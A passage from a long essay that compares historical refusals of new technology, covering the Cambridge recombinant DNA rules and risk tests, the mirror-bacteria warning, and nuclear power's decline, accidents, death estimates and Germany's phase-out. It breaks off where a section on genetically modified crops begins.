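- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 level.
- Laboratories had to test their altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics.
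- They had to try to detect whether the bacteria were living in their workers' intestines, and report any unusual illness.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a new city committee oversaw them all.

The council banned experiments that called for stricter containment than P3 with EK2. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and could lose the use of their laboratory.

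Scientists on both sides praised the board (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, objected only that the EK2 rule for P3 work was stricter than necessary. The board's chairman answered that the rule added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Vellucci proposed a total ban, lost, and then voted with the other eight members for the ordinance, but he filed an affidavit saying he was still against it. Barbara Ackermann, the councilor who steered the ordinance through, said that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories they would do it "in their basements in Belmont" (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

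Leber argues that historians, journalists and activists later mythologized the events in Cambridge as the high point of the national debate and a model of public participation, when the events were less revolutionary. Ann Arbor, Michigan, had considered local rules earlier, and one board is not enough evidence that residents' panels, which people now also propose for AI, generally decide well. Still, this board's members began in a frightened city and reached a position close to the one that later evidence supported.

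### How the fear was tested

The laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, came from a patient's stool in 1922. After half a century on laboratory food, it had lost much of what a wild strain needs to live in a gut. In 1975 two British groups had volunteers swallow large doses, in some cases billions of bacteria, and the bacteria disappeared from their stools within days. Plasmids could pass to the volunteers' own bacteria, but rarely. The guidelines favored plasmids that don't move easily by themselves.

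Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to consider whether researchers could accidentally turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. Researchers had already deliberately added genes that help other strains cause diarrhea, and K-12 still didn't behave like a dangerous germ. The specialists agreed almost unanimously that a stray piece of foreign DNA wouldn't make it one. Biologists also had growing evidence that bacteria swap DNA in nature in much the same way as in the laboratory, so the combinations researchers were making were probably less novel than people had supposed.

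The fear about tumor viruses remained. In 1979 Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH tested it in a P4 laboratory. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumors but doesn't harm people. They put its DNA into K-12, fed the bacteria to mice or injected them, and checked whether the mice caught the virus. Mice that received bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA didn't catch it. Some preparations with two copies joined end to end did infect mice when injected, but they were far less infectious than the virus itself.

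Critics objected that the experiment tested only one virus and one strain of bacterium, and that any infection at all showed a new route by which viral genes could reach an animal. The first point is fair, so the result is weak evidence about toxin genes or organisms released outdoors on purpose, such as modified crops. On the second, laboratories were already growing the virus, and if splicing its DNA into K-12 made it much less infectious, workers had more reason to fear the virus itself than the modified bacteria.

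The NIH loosened its rules in steps. Under the 1976 guidelines, a scientist who wanted to clone random pieces of human DNA in *E. coli* needed either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with bacteria even weaker than EK2. The NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments from January 1979, and a year later it let most work with K-12 be done in an ordinary P1 laboratory. It removed most of the remaining prohibitions in 1982. The 1979 change came before the polyoma results, so it rested on the gut studies and the judgment of the infectious disease specialists.

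### What the delay cost

The 1974 pause required little sacrifice. It covered two types of experiment for seven months, and the people who gave up the work knew its value best.

The Cambridge moratorium was cheaper still. Harvard's new laboratory wasn't going to be ready until May or June of 1977, so the city was mostly refusing permission to use something that didn't exist. MIT did have P3 space standing ready. The ordinance cost more than the moratorium. Scheffler quotes a letter from David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had signed the 1974 letter himself, complaining that Cambridge forbade research the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and in New York, and Walter Gilbert took his insulin experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory at Porton Down. (His team came home with a rat gene by mistake.)

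The strict national rules of 1976 to 1979 probably did the most harm, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The history of insulin suggests the harm was modest. The company Genentech avoided some of the restrictions by building the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of cutting it out of human DNA. It made insulin in bacteria in 1978 and had a product on sale a few years later. In the meantime, diabetics used insulin from pigs and cattle, which worked for most of them.

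Growth hormone is a more troubling example. Doctors used to extract it from the glands of corpses, and some batches carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. In France, more than 100 people who received the hormone as children, mostly in the mid-1980s, later died of the disease. In 1985, American regulators approved a safe version made in bacteria. If the gene-splicing rules delayed the whole field by a year, some of those children might otherwise have received the safe version in time. But Genentech had made the hormone in bacteria by 1979, so clinical trials and approval, not the rules, caused most of the wait. Nobody in 1974 could have known about the contamination.

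### What the delay bought

In return, biologists got weakened strains, tests of the main danger, and a working set of rules by the time companies wanted to use the method in large tanks. In 1974 the expected benefit was large compared with a delay of seven months to a few experiments, so the pause was wise on the evidence of the time, even though the hazard turned out to be negligible for the K-12 strain. Vellucci's total ban would have been a mistake, because by early 1977 the gut studies were out, the guidelines were in force, and other cities would have taken the research.

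Many people also credit Cambridge's rules with the biotechnology industry that now surrounds MIT. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance made the city friendly to business and anchored the industry there. Scheffler's evidence from company records makes this more believable. When Biogen, which Gilbert helped found, was choosing a site in 1980, an executive reported that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places but that "the battle has been fought". A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried neighboring Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents turned up, the city wouldn't issue a permit, and the company ended up in Cambridge.

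Banks and landlords later asked for proof of city approval before lending or leasing. In the spring of 1982 nobody came to the hearings to oppose Biogen's expansion. That June a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer pointed questions from city officials, but the new plant still opened a year later. Even Vellucci changed his mind once he saw the tax revenue. He privately warned the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him in public, but said he wanted him there. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules of this kind.

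This doesn't show that the rules created the industry. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be close to MIT and Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge whatever the rules were. California's companies did very well in towns that left them alone, and in 1982 the New York Times attributed the industry's faster early growth there to looser regulation. It is safer to conclude that strict rules didn't drive the industry away, and that companies which need permits value stable rules.

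### Was the risk exaggerated?

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, he campaigned against any legislation on gene splicing from 1975 on. Many others later agreed that scientists had frightened the public over nothing. A voluntary pause can look like an admission of danger. Residents of Somerville reasoned that if the work had scared the experts five years earlier, residents had a right to be scared too.

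Much of the evidence that the risk was small came from studies done because of the alarm, so Watson's side was partly relying on results of the caution it criticized. A better criticism is that the organizers asked the wrong experts. Molecular biologists knew how to splice genes but not what makes a germ spread. If the Falmouth specialists had met in 1974 instead of 1977, the rules might have been milder and ended sooner.

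Some fears were poorly founded even then. Critics at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), worried about *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts" and preferred to collect more pig pancreases. But the gut digests insulin, which is why diabetics have to inject it.

### What the scientists left out

Critics on the other side thought the Asilomar meeting was too narrow, because the organizers limited it to laboratory safety and deliberately excluded biological weapons and human genetic modification. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was both overblown and underblown, because almost everyone worried about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

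He was right about which danger was worse. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program in which scientists used gene splicing to make dangerous bacteria resist several antibiotics at once. This was close to one of the two types of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to postpone. No discussion at Asilomar would have stopped a secret program, and the Soviet government had already signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Still, if the meeting had discussed weapons, other governments might have watched more closely.

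Commerce was also missing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, a few months after both men had signed the letter, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. Activists in Science for the People argued in *Dealing With Experts* that scientists whose careers depended on quick results would weigh the risks differently from most working people. Later tests supported the scientists' conclusions about K-12, but that difference still justifies having people with no stake in the research decide what counts as safe enough, as Sullivan's board did. The organizers had a fair defense on ethics, because in 1975 nobody could reliably alter a human embryo, while laboratories needed to know at once whether to sterilize their waste.

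### Mirror bacteria

In February 2025 several hundred people returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They discussed much of what the first meeting had left out, including weapons, the release of engineered organisms and the use of AI in biology. They didn't try to write rules for the whole field, as the 1975 meeting had, which would have been hard because the field had grown so much.

They also discussed a newer warning. In December 2024, 38 scientists said that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes. Many of the molecules of life exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use mostly one form of each. Their proteins are built from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by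 the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria depend on shape too. A mirror bacterium might escape both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it.

No mirror organism exists. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organization RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to develop one in 10 to 30 years. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some of the scientists who could help build it are pushing to ban or heavily restrict the work. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, takes that title from a remark by the synthetic biologist John Glass. As in 1974, specialists are ahead of the public in calling for restraint, though headlines about the end of humanity are already giving the public a picture of the danger.

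The case for refusing to build mirror life is stronger than the case against gene splicing was. Refusing gives up little now, since chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without living cells. The main loss would be a possible cheap way to manufacture them later. If the warning is right, the harm could be enormous and irreversible. Researchers also can't run the equivalent of the K-12 studies, because they would have to build the organism to see whether it survives in a gut. They can still test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells respond to mirror-image proteins, and they are working on ways to detect mirror life (Nield 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*).

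Deciding which mirror-image research to restrict is hard. A ban on all of it would stop useful chemistry that can't reproduce or spread, including work on mirror-image drugs, which are attractive because the body breaks them down slowly. Berg's committee handled a similar problem by naming the experiments it wanted scientists to postpone. For mirror life, the list might start with a complete self-copying cell. Scientists would then have to decide whether to add the steps just before it, such as building a mirror-image ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins. That ribosome would be useful for making drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building the cell.

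## Nuclear power

Biologists settled most of their fears about gene splicing within about five years, partly by feeding altered bacteria to volunteers and mice. Engineers could not test reactors that way. The major accidents people feared were rare by any estimate, and engineers needed decades of operation to learn how rare. Meanwhile, governments had to decide whether to build, keep or close hundreds of plants.

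### Did the fear come first?

In the 1950s the American government wanted reactors more than the power companies did, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986). President Eisenhower's National Security Council made competitive nuclear power a national goal in 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated reactors, lent companies fuel and paid for research. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that the worst possible accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Private insurers would cover only a small part of such a loss, so Congress promised public money and capped what the companies would owe. The insurers were warier than the public, three quarters of whom had supported nuclear power in a 1956 survey.

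Power companies became keen on reactors after 1963, when one in New Jersey announced that its Oyster Creek reactor would be cheaper to run than a conventional plant. General Electric and Westinghouse sold several early plants at fixed prices and, by Penney's account, lost about $1 billion on them. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, says these guarantees set off a rush to order reactors. American companies ordered about 23 a year between 1965 and 1973. In 1972 the AEC forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country ended up with just under 100.

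People living near proposed sites began to object in the early 1960s. At Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, a power company wanted to put a reactor on a headland beside the San Andreas Fault. Opponents first complained about losing the headland, then released balloons to show where radioactive dust might drift. Geologists found a fault through the pit dug for the reactor, the AEC's staff doubted that the design could withstand a large earthquake, and the company withdrew in 1964. This refusal looks wise on the evidence of the time, because the hazard was real and the company could build somewhere else.

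Whole states and countries were slower to refuse nuclear power. In 1976 voters in seven American states rejected measures to restrict new reactors, mostly by wide margins. But that year California's legislature barred new plants until the government had dealt with their waste.

Austria rejected nuclear power before any famous accident. In November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters opposed opening the finished plant at Zwentendorf. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. The margin was too small to say whether fear of radiation decided the vote. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the electricity companies later built a coal-fired plant nearby at Dürnrohr.

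The larger refusals followed accidents. Swedes voted for a gradual phase-out in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. In Italy's 1987 referendum, after Chernobyl, the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent on each of three questions, and in 2011, after Fukushima, 94 percent of voters rejected a plan to start again, according to AI Impacts. By 1987 Italians had experienced some of the danger as well as imagined it, since their government had stopped the sale of leafy vegetables the year before because of Chernobyl's fallout. A vote against nuclear power didn't always end it. Sweden set 2010 as the date for closing its last reactor but still runs six.

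### Why American companies stopped ordering reactors

Orders for American reactors collapsed four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, though people often date the end of American reactor building to the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) notes that many scholars put the turning point in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) gives the yearly counts.

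| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Companies cancelled 52 of these 100 reactors before the end of 1978. They had also deferred 70 others by September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978.

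One reason was that electricity demand began growing more slowly. By Penney's figures, it grew by 7.3 percent a year from 1960 to 1973 and by 2.2 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. In the ten years or so it took to plan and build a reactor, a power company would have to double its output at the first rate but increase it by only about a quarter at the second.

Borrowing also became more expensive as construction slowed down. Suppose a company builds a plant in equal yearly installments and borrows all the money. If construction takes four years and the company pays 6 percent interest, the interest adds about 9 percent to the cost by the time the plant opens. If it takes ten years at 10 percent, the interest adds about 59 percent. The longer construction takes, the more a higher interest rate adds to the cost, so the extra cost can't be divided neatly between the delay, which critics of regulation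 blame, and the interest rate, which its defenders blame.

When companies explained their cancellations, they cited lower demand forecasts in about half the cases. Trouble raising capital was the only reason for five units and a factor in 39 more. Changing regulations and licensing delays contributed to 37, but were never the only reason. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also lists demand and finance first, then a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system and doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power. *Trends in nuclear power*, from the same period, argues that overregulation wasn't the main cause.

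Critics of the regulators can also cite strong figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, and by 1978 it was imposing about 1.3 new requirements every working day, according to Penney. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Jack Devanney, a leading critic of the NRC, estimates that the later plants cost up to $10,000 per kilowatt to build, in 2024 dollars and before interest. He thinks a well-run program could sell nuclear electricity for 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

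*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Local opposition could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the states that affect the cost of reactors more than that of coal plants.

But the NRC was responding to safety problems as well as public pressure, and it would have been negligent to ignore them. Companies had gone from small reactors to very large ones without building many in between, and operating the large ones revealed problems that nobody had planned for. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled much of the safety equipment of a running reactor.

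Slower demand probably explains most of the collapse in orders in 1975, which was too sudden to result from a slow rise in public fear. But it doesn't explain why companies cancelled about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity between 1972 and 1982 and only 23 gigawatts of coal, oil and gas. Reactors were riskier because they took longer to build, cost more, and had unpredictable final costs, and changing rules contributed to all three problems. The rules were even more important in discouraging companies from ordering reactors again when demand recovered.

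Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the number of nuclear plants almost stopped growing after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and that the slowdown was mainly in democracies. They also found that interest groups used public fear of nuclear power for their own ends. In the United States, campaign donations from fossil fuel companies rose, and members of Congress who received them voted against nuclear bills more often. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not to speak about other safety issues.

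Makarin and colleagues estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because reactors were not built, though they say nobody should take the figure literally. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* explains that the estimate assumes countries would have built 389 more plants if the earlier trend had continued. The American share, 141 million years, is especially doubtful because American companies had ordered no reactors since 1978. The plants that opened in the mid-1980s were the last of the old orders, so the trend was ending anyway.

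### What the experts predicted

The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident, and the NRC published his report in 1975. His team listed the ways each part could fail and combined their probabilities. If a pump fails one time in 100 and so does its backup, both fail together one time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But if a single fire can disable both pumps, and such a fire happens one time in 1,000, then losing both is about ten times as likely as the multiplication suggests. The fire at Browns Ferry disabled equipment and its backups together in this way.

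Rasmussen estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, so a country with 100 reactors would have a meltdown about every 200 years. He thought that most meltdowns would harm few people, and that an accident would kill 1,000 or more about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would. The worst accident he considered would kill 3,300 people quickly and many more later through cancer. In 1978 a review panel found that he had greatly understated the uncertainty in his numbers, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for his report's summary. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted ten weeks later.

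By the end of March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total. Five large ones had melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown in about 2,900 years of operation, roughly seven times the rate Rasmussen had estimated, or four times if Fukushima counts as one accident. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since he studied American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. That difference matters much less in judging the estimate of Herbert Kouts, who had put the odds of a major catastrophe at one in a billion years or longer.

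Rasmussen was right that a meltdown need not kill many people. The accident at Three Mile Island released so little radiation that researchers have found no clear harm to people living nearby. He had also warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes could be more dangerous than a large pipe bursting. The accident was caused by a stuck valve and confused operators.

People who imagined a reactor exploding like an atomic bomb were mistaken about the physics, but those who expected a serious accident within their lifetimes that would make the surrounding country uninhabitable were right, and the official estimates were wrong. Most of the people who expected such an accident did overestimate the number of deaths.

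### How many people died?

About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, most from radiation. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, largely from drinking contaminated milk, but doctors cured nearly all of them. A group of United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die because of the accident. The total rises to about 9,000 if it includes the less contaminated parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of about 6,700 to 38,000. Critics of nuclear power included more people in their estimates, which run from 30,000 to more than 90,000 deaths.

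The range is so wide because nobody can count these deaths. Researchers calculate them with the linear no-threshold rule, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, however small the dose. Suppose 100 million people each receive 1 millisievert, less than half of what people get from natural sources in a year. At the usual risk estimate of about 5 percent per sievert, the rule gives 5,000 deaths. About 20 million of these people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra 5,000 or rule them out.

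Penney thinks the rule is absurd and that it did the industry great harm by making small releases look deadly. But researchers calculate most deaths from coal smoke in a similar way, by applying small risks to very large populations. Someone who dismisses Chernobyl's distant cancer deaths as a product of arithmetic should be equally suspicious of the estimates of deaths from coal smoke, and vice versa.

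The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident, and AI Impacts reports predictions of future cancer deaths ranging from zero to a few hundred. The evacuation was far deadlier. Officials have linked more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the stress and disruption that followed the disaster, mostly among old people forced out of homes, hospitals and nursing homes. Opponents of nuclear power can fairly count these deaths against it, because a country with reactors will sometimes have to evacuate people. Supporters can reply that a smaller evacuation would have killed fewer. Both are probably right, and the practical lesson is to plan to move frail people slowly or let them stay.

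Fear itself also does harm. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes a survey of Ukrainians 20 years after the accident, in which people whose extra dose equaled only one year of natural radiation were less satisfied with their lives.

AI Impacts uses estimates from the research website Our World in Data of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power, 3 for natural gas and 25 for coal. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the United States uses about 4,000 a year.) The nuclear figure includes deaths from the Fukushima evacuation but only a few hundred from Chernobyl, so critics have reason to question it. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s, so if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, it would add 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, 20 times the figure above. That would still be a fifth of the rate for gas and about a fortieth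 of the rate for coal.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany is the best place to measure the consequences of a refusal, because the government closed working reactors and researchers could see what replaced them. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, then reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident. It shut eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011, though two of those eight had already been idle for years. The last three closed in April 2023.

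Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the closures with hourly data from German power plants for 2010 to 2019, using a method described in *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022). They trained a machine learning model to predict how much electricity each plant would produce each hour, based on demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and the limits of the grid. They then ran the model with the closures and again as though the reactors had stayed open, and estimated the effect of the phase-out as the difference between the two runs.

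Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after the study allowed for faster investment in renewables. Its published version estimates that the phase-out cost 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly because more people died from air pollution.

An earlier draft from 2019 put the cost higher, at about $12 billion, and people still quote it widely. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) gives the draft's figures, which show how such a cost is calculated.

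| Yearly effect in the 2019 draft | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More expensive electricity | Estimated from the model | $1.6 billion |
| Extra carbon dioxide | 36 million tons × $50 | $1.8 billion |
| Extra deaths from air pollution | 1,100 deaths × $7.9 million | $8.7 billion |
| Avoided accidents and waste | 53 terawatt-hours × about $3 per megawatt-hour | −$0.2 billion |

The draft counted only deaths in Germany, though smoke crosses borders. It may overstate some of the carbon cost, because German power plants need permits under a Europe-wide cap on emissions, and when those plants use more permits, companies elsewhere may have to emit less.

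The last entry is the most questionable. The published total of 3 to 8 billion euros, spread over the same 53 terawatt-hours, is about 57 to 151 euros per megawatt-hour. Treating euros and dollars as equal, the benefits of closing the reactors would therefore have to be some 20 to 50 times the usual estimate for the phase-out to pay for itself. ACSH, an American advocacy group that usually defends industry, points out that even $30 per megawatt-hour, far above any estimate in the literature, would bring the avoided cost to only about $2 billion a year.

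Real accidents provide another way to check the sum. ACSH uses a cost of $750 billion for Fukushima, which is near the top of the published estimates and more than three times the Japanese government's own. By March 2011, two accidents had forced people out of a large area for years, in about 14,500 years of reactor operation. Ten German reactors running for another 21 years would have added 210 years, so at the same rate the chance of such an accident was about 3 percent. Three percent of $750 billion is about $22 billion, or $1 billion a year. That is at least five times the draft's figure for avoided accidents and waste, but only a third of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

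To close the gap, a defender of the phase-out would have to assume both that an accident in Germany would cost three times as much and that German reactors were as dangerous as the world average. The first assumption has some basis, because Germany is crowded and the wind blew most of Fukushima's radiation out to sea. The second is harder to defend, because the average includes a Soviet design without a proper containment building and a plant on a coast known for tsunamis, while German reactors had strong containment buildings and faced no tsunamis. Closing the reactors before the coal plants was probably a mistake on the evidence available in 2011, when much was already known about coal smoke. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the government never did a cost-benefit assessment.

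The best political defense of Germany's phase-out is that it won support for wind and solar power. The coalition that agreed to close the reactors also introduced generous payments for renewable electricity, and perhaps it couldn't have done one without the other, though nobody can test this. Even if it's true, it justifies the 2000 agreement better than the hurried closures of 2011, because by then Germany had already built a large renewable industry.

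*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) estimates a much larger toll of 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons of added greenhouse gas emissions by March 2026. Two pro-nuclear organizations published the report, which assumes that every reactor would have kept producing as much as in 2010 and that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output until 2023. But the oldest reactor opened in the mid-1970s, so some might have closed by now for ordinary reasons, and the hourly study found that imports replaced part of the output. These figures are better read as upper estimates.

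### What the United States gave up

AI Impacts made a similar estimate for the United States, where rules and costs did more than any vote to stop new reactors. It supposes that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from new reactors instead of coal or gas, and it values carbon dioxide at $51 a ton.

| Source of 800 terawatt-hours | Deaths a year | Climate damage a year |
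|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20 | $0.1 billion |
| Natural gas | 2,000 | $20 billion |
| Coal | 20,000 | $30 billion |

AI Impacts also assumes that under better rules nuclear electricity would cost about the same as gas and $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save another $16 billion a year. To check this, it starts from $150 per megawatt-hour for a new American reactor. Construction makes up about 80 percent of that, and South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost. Cutting construction to the South Korean level brings the total to $60, within the range for gas and below the range for coal.

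Much depends on the assumption about South Korea. Korean companies built the same designs repeatedly with experienced crews, and it isn't clear that changing American rules would give the United States the same skills. In the 1970s, the French government launched a huge reactor program without a public or parliamentary debate and quickly built plants that now supply about 70 percent of the country's electricity. Yet France's newest reactor, at Flamanville, opened in 2024, 12 years late and at about four times the planned cost. Fierce public opposition can't fully explain such overruns.

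The death toll for coal may also be too high for the United States. A National Research Council study that Scientific American cites considered replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005. Those reactors made nearly 800 terawatt-hours, almost exactly the amount in the AI Impacts estimate, but the study predicted thousands of extra deaths a year, not 20,000. Coal plants of the 1970s were dirtier and so probably caused more deaths. Either way, the refusal led to thousands of American deaths a year for as long as coal was the alternative.

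### What the opponents got right

**Waste.** The United States still has nowhere to put its spent fuel permanently, so most of it stays at the power stations. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that states with reactors are becoming storage sites without having agreed to it, and that leaks could reach groundwater. The amount is small, since all the spent fuel that American power stations have produced would cover a football field to a depth of less than ten yards. Finland has built a deep underground store, so the problem is at least partly political. But the US government promised a solution decades ago and hasn't delivered one, which gives people a good reason to doubt its other promises.

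**Weapons.** A country with reactors and a plant for separating plutonium is closer to having a bomb. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This is a strong reason to control which countries get the technology, but it has little bearing on American or French reactors, since both countries already have weapons.

**Overruns.** A utility consortium in Washington State abandoned two partly built reactors in 1982 and defaulted on $2.2 billion of bonds, according to Power Magazine. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The Energy Information Administration found that customers and taxpayers paid most of the cost of reactors cancelled up to 1982, although they had little say in the decisions. People who opposed a plant because they expected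 to pay for it were often right.

People who discover a cover-up will reasonably doubt the next reassurance, even if it's true. When an experimental reactor in Idaho partly melted in 1955, the US Atomic Energy Commission covered it up, but the news leaked. After Chernobyl, the operators of a German reactor at Hamm-Uentrop tried to hide a radioactive release from their reactor.

An accident also does harm far beyond the deaths it causes. The Chernobyl response took more than half a million workers and cost about $68 billion, according to Makarin and colleagues. Belarus was still spending 22 percent of its national budget on the consequences in 1991, and more than 300,000 people eventually lost their homes.

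### Closing, keeping and building

Whether a refusal was mistaken depends mostly on whether the reactors already existed and what was used instead. AI Impacts reports an estimate of about $29 per megawatt-hour for keeping an existing American reactor running, against $129 to $198 for a new one. New wind farms cost $26 to $54 and large solar plants $29 to $42, though these figures exclude the cost of providing power when there is too little wind or sun. Closing a sound reactor early therefore gives up cheap, clean power, but a country that builds wind, solar and storage today instead of a new reactor may be making a sensible choice, whether or not it fears radiation.

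In the 1970s the alternative to nuclear power was usually coal, and many leading environmentalists said openly that they preferred it, at least for a while. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* lists several. People already knew that coal smoke killed, because thousands had died in the London smog of 1952. Refusing a well-sited reactor then was probably a mistake in a country that needed the electricity and would otherwise burn coal. Austria could get much of its power from its rivers, so it lost less by refusing, though the coal plant at Dürnrohr suggests it still lost something. Cancelling an American reactor was not a mistake when nobody needed its electricity.

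Refusing to build new reactors can also leave a country relying on more dangerous old ones. Makarin and colleagues found that after democracies stopped building new plants, they kept their old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that older plants reported more incidents.

Japan gave up its reactors most abruptly, shutting all of them after Fukushima and burning imported fuel instead. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it for heating. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold by 2014. A pause to check for earthquake and tsunami risks was reasonable, but keeping nearly every reactor closed for years was much harder to justify.

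### The recent change of mind

Public opinion in the United States and Germany has shifted toward nuclear power. Pew found that 59 percent of American adults favored building more nuclear plants in 2025, up from 43 percent in 2020, and Gallup found similar support that year. In Germany, 81 percent backed the nuclear phase-out in 2015. When the last reactors closed in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut off much of the country's gas, a majority wanted to keep them. A 2025 poll found that about 55 percent of Germans wanted to return to nuclear power.

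Governments have moved in the same direction. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, South Korea had already shelved its own plan, and Italy's government has drafted a law to allow reactors again. In January 2026 the company that ran the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. About three quarters of voters in a referendum that August wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

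The US Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up the approval of new reactor designs. In May 2025 President Trump signed four orders calling for nuclear output to quadruple within 25 years and for the NRC's authority to shrink. Technology companies want the electricity for data centers. The Carnegie Endowment argues that people living near the new plants would get few of the jobs and little of the power, while a weaker regulator would give them less protection and information. If so, they would have some of the grievances that drove the opposition in the 1970s.

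Closed reactors are harder to bring back than public support. The American company Holtec has been working to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022 but had not been dismantled. In Germany, crews have been dismantling the closed reactors, and Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, who favor restarting them, concede that every month of this work makes a restart less likely.

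## Genetically modified crops

The people who did most to reject genetically modified crops have lost very little by it. A European shopper who refuses an engineered tomato can buy an ordinary one at about the same price, whereas a country that gives up its reactors has to replace their electricity, often with coal. Most of the losses from rejecting modified crops fell on farmers and on people in poorer countries.

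### How the two traits work

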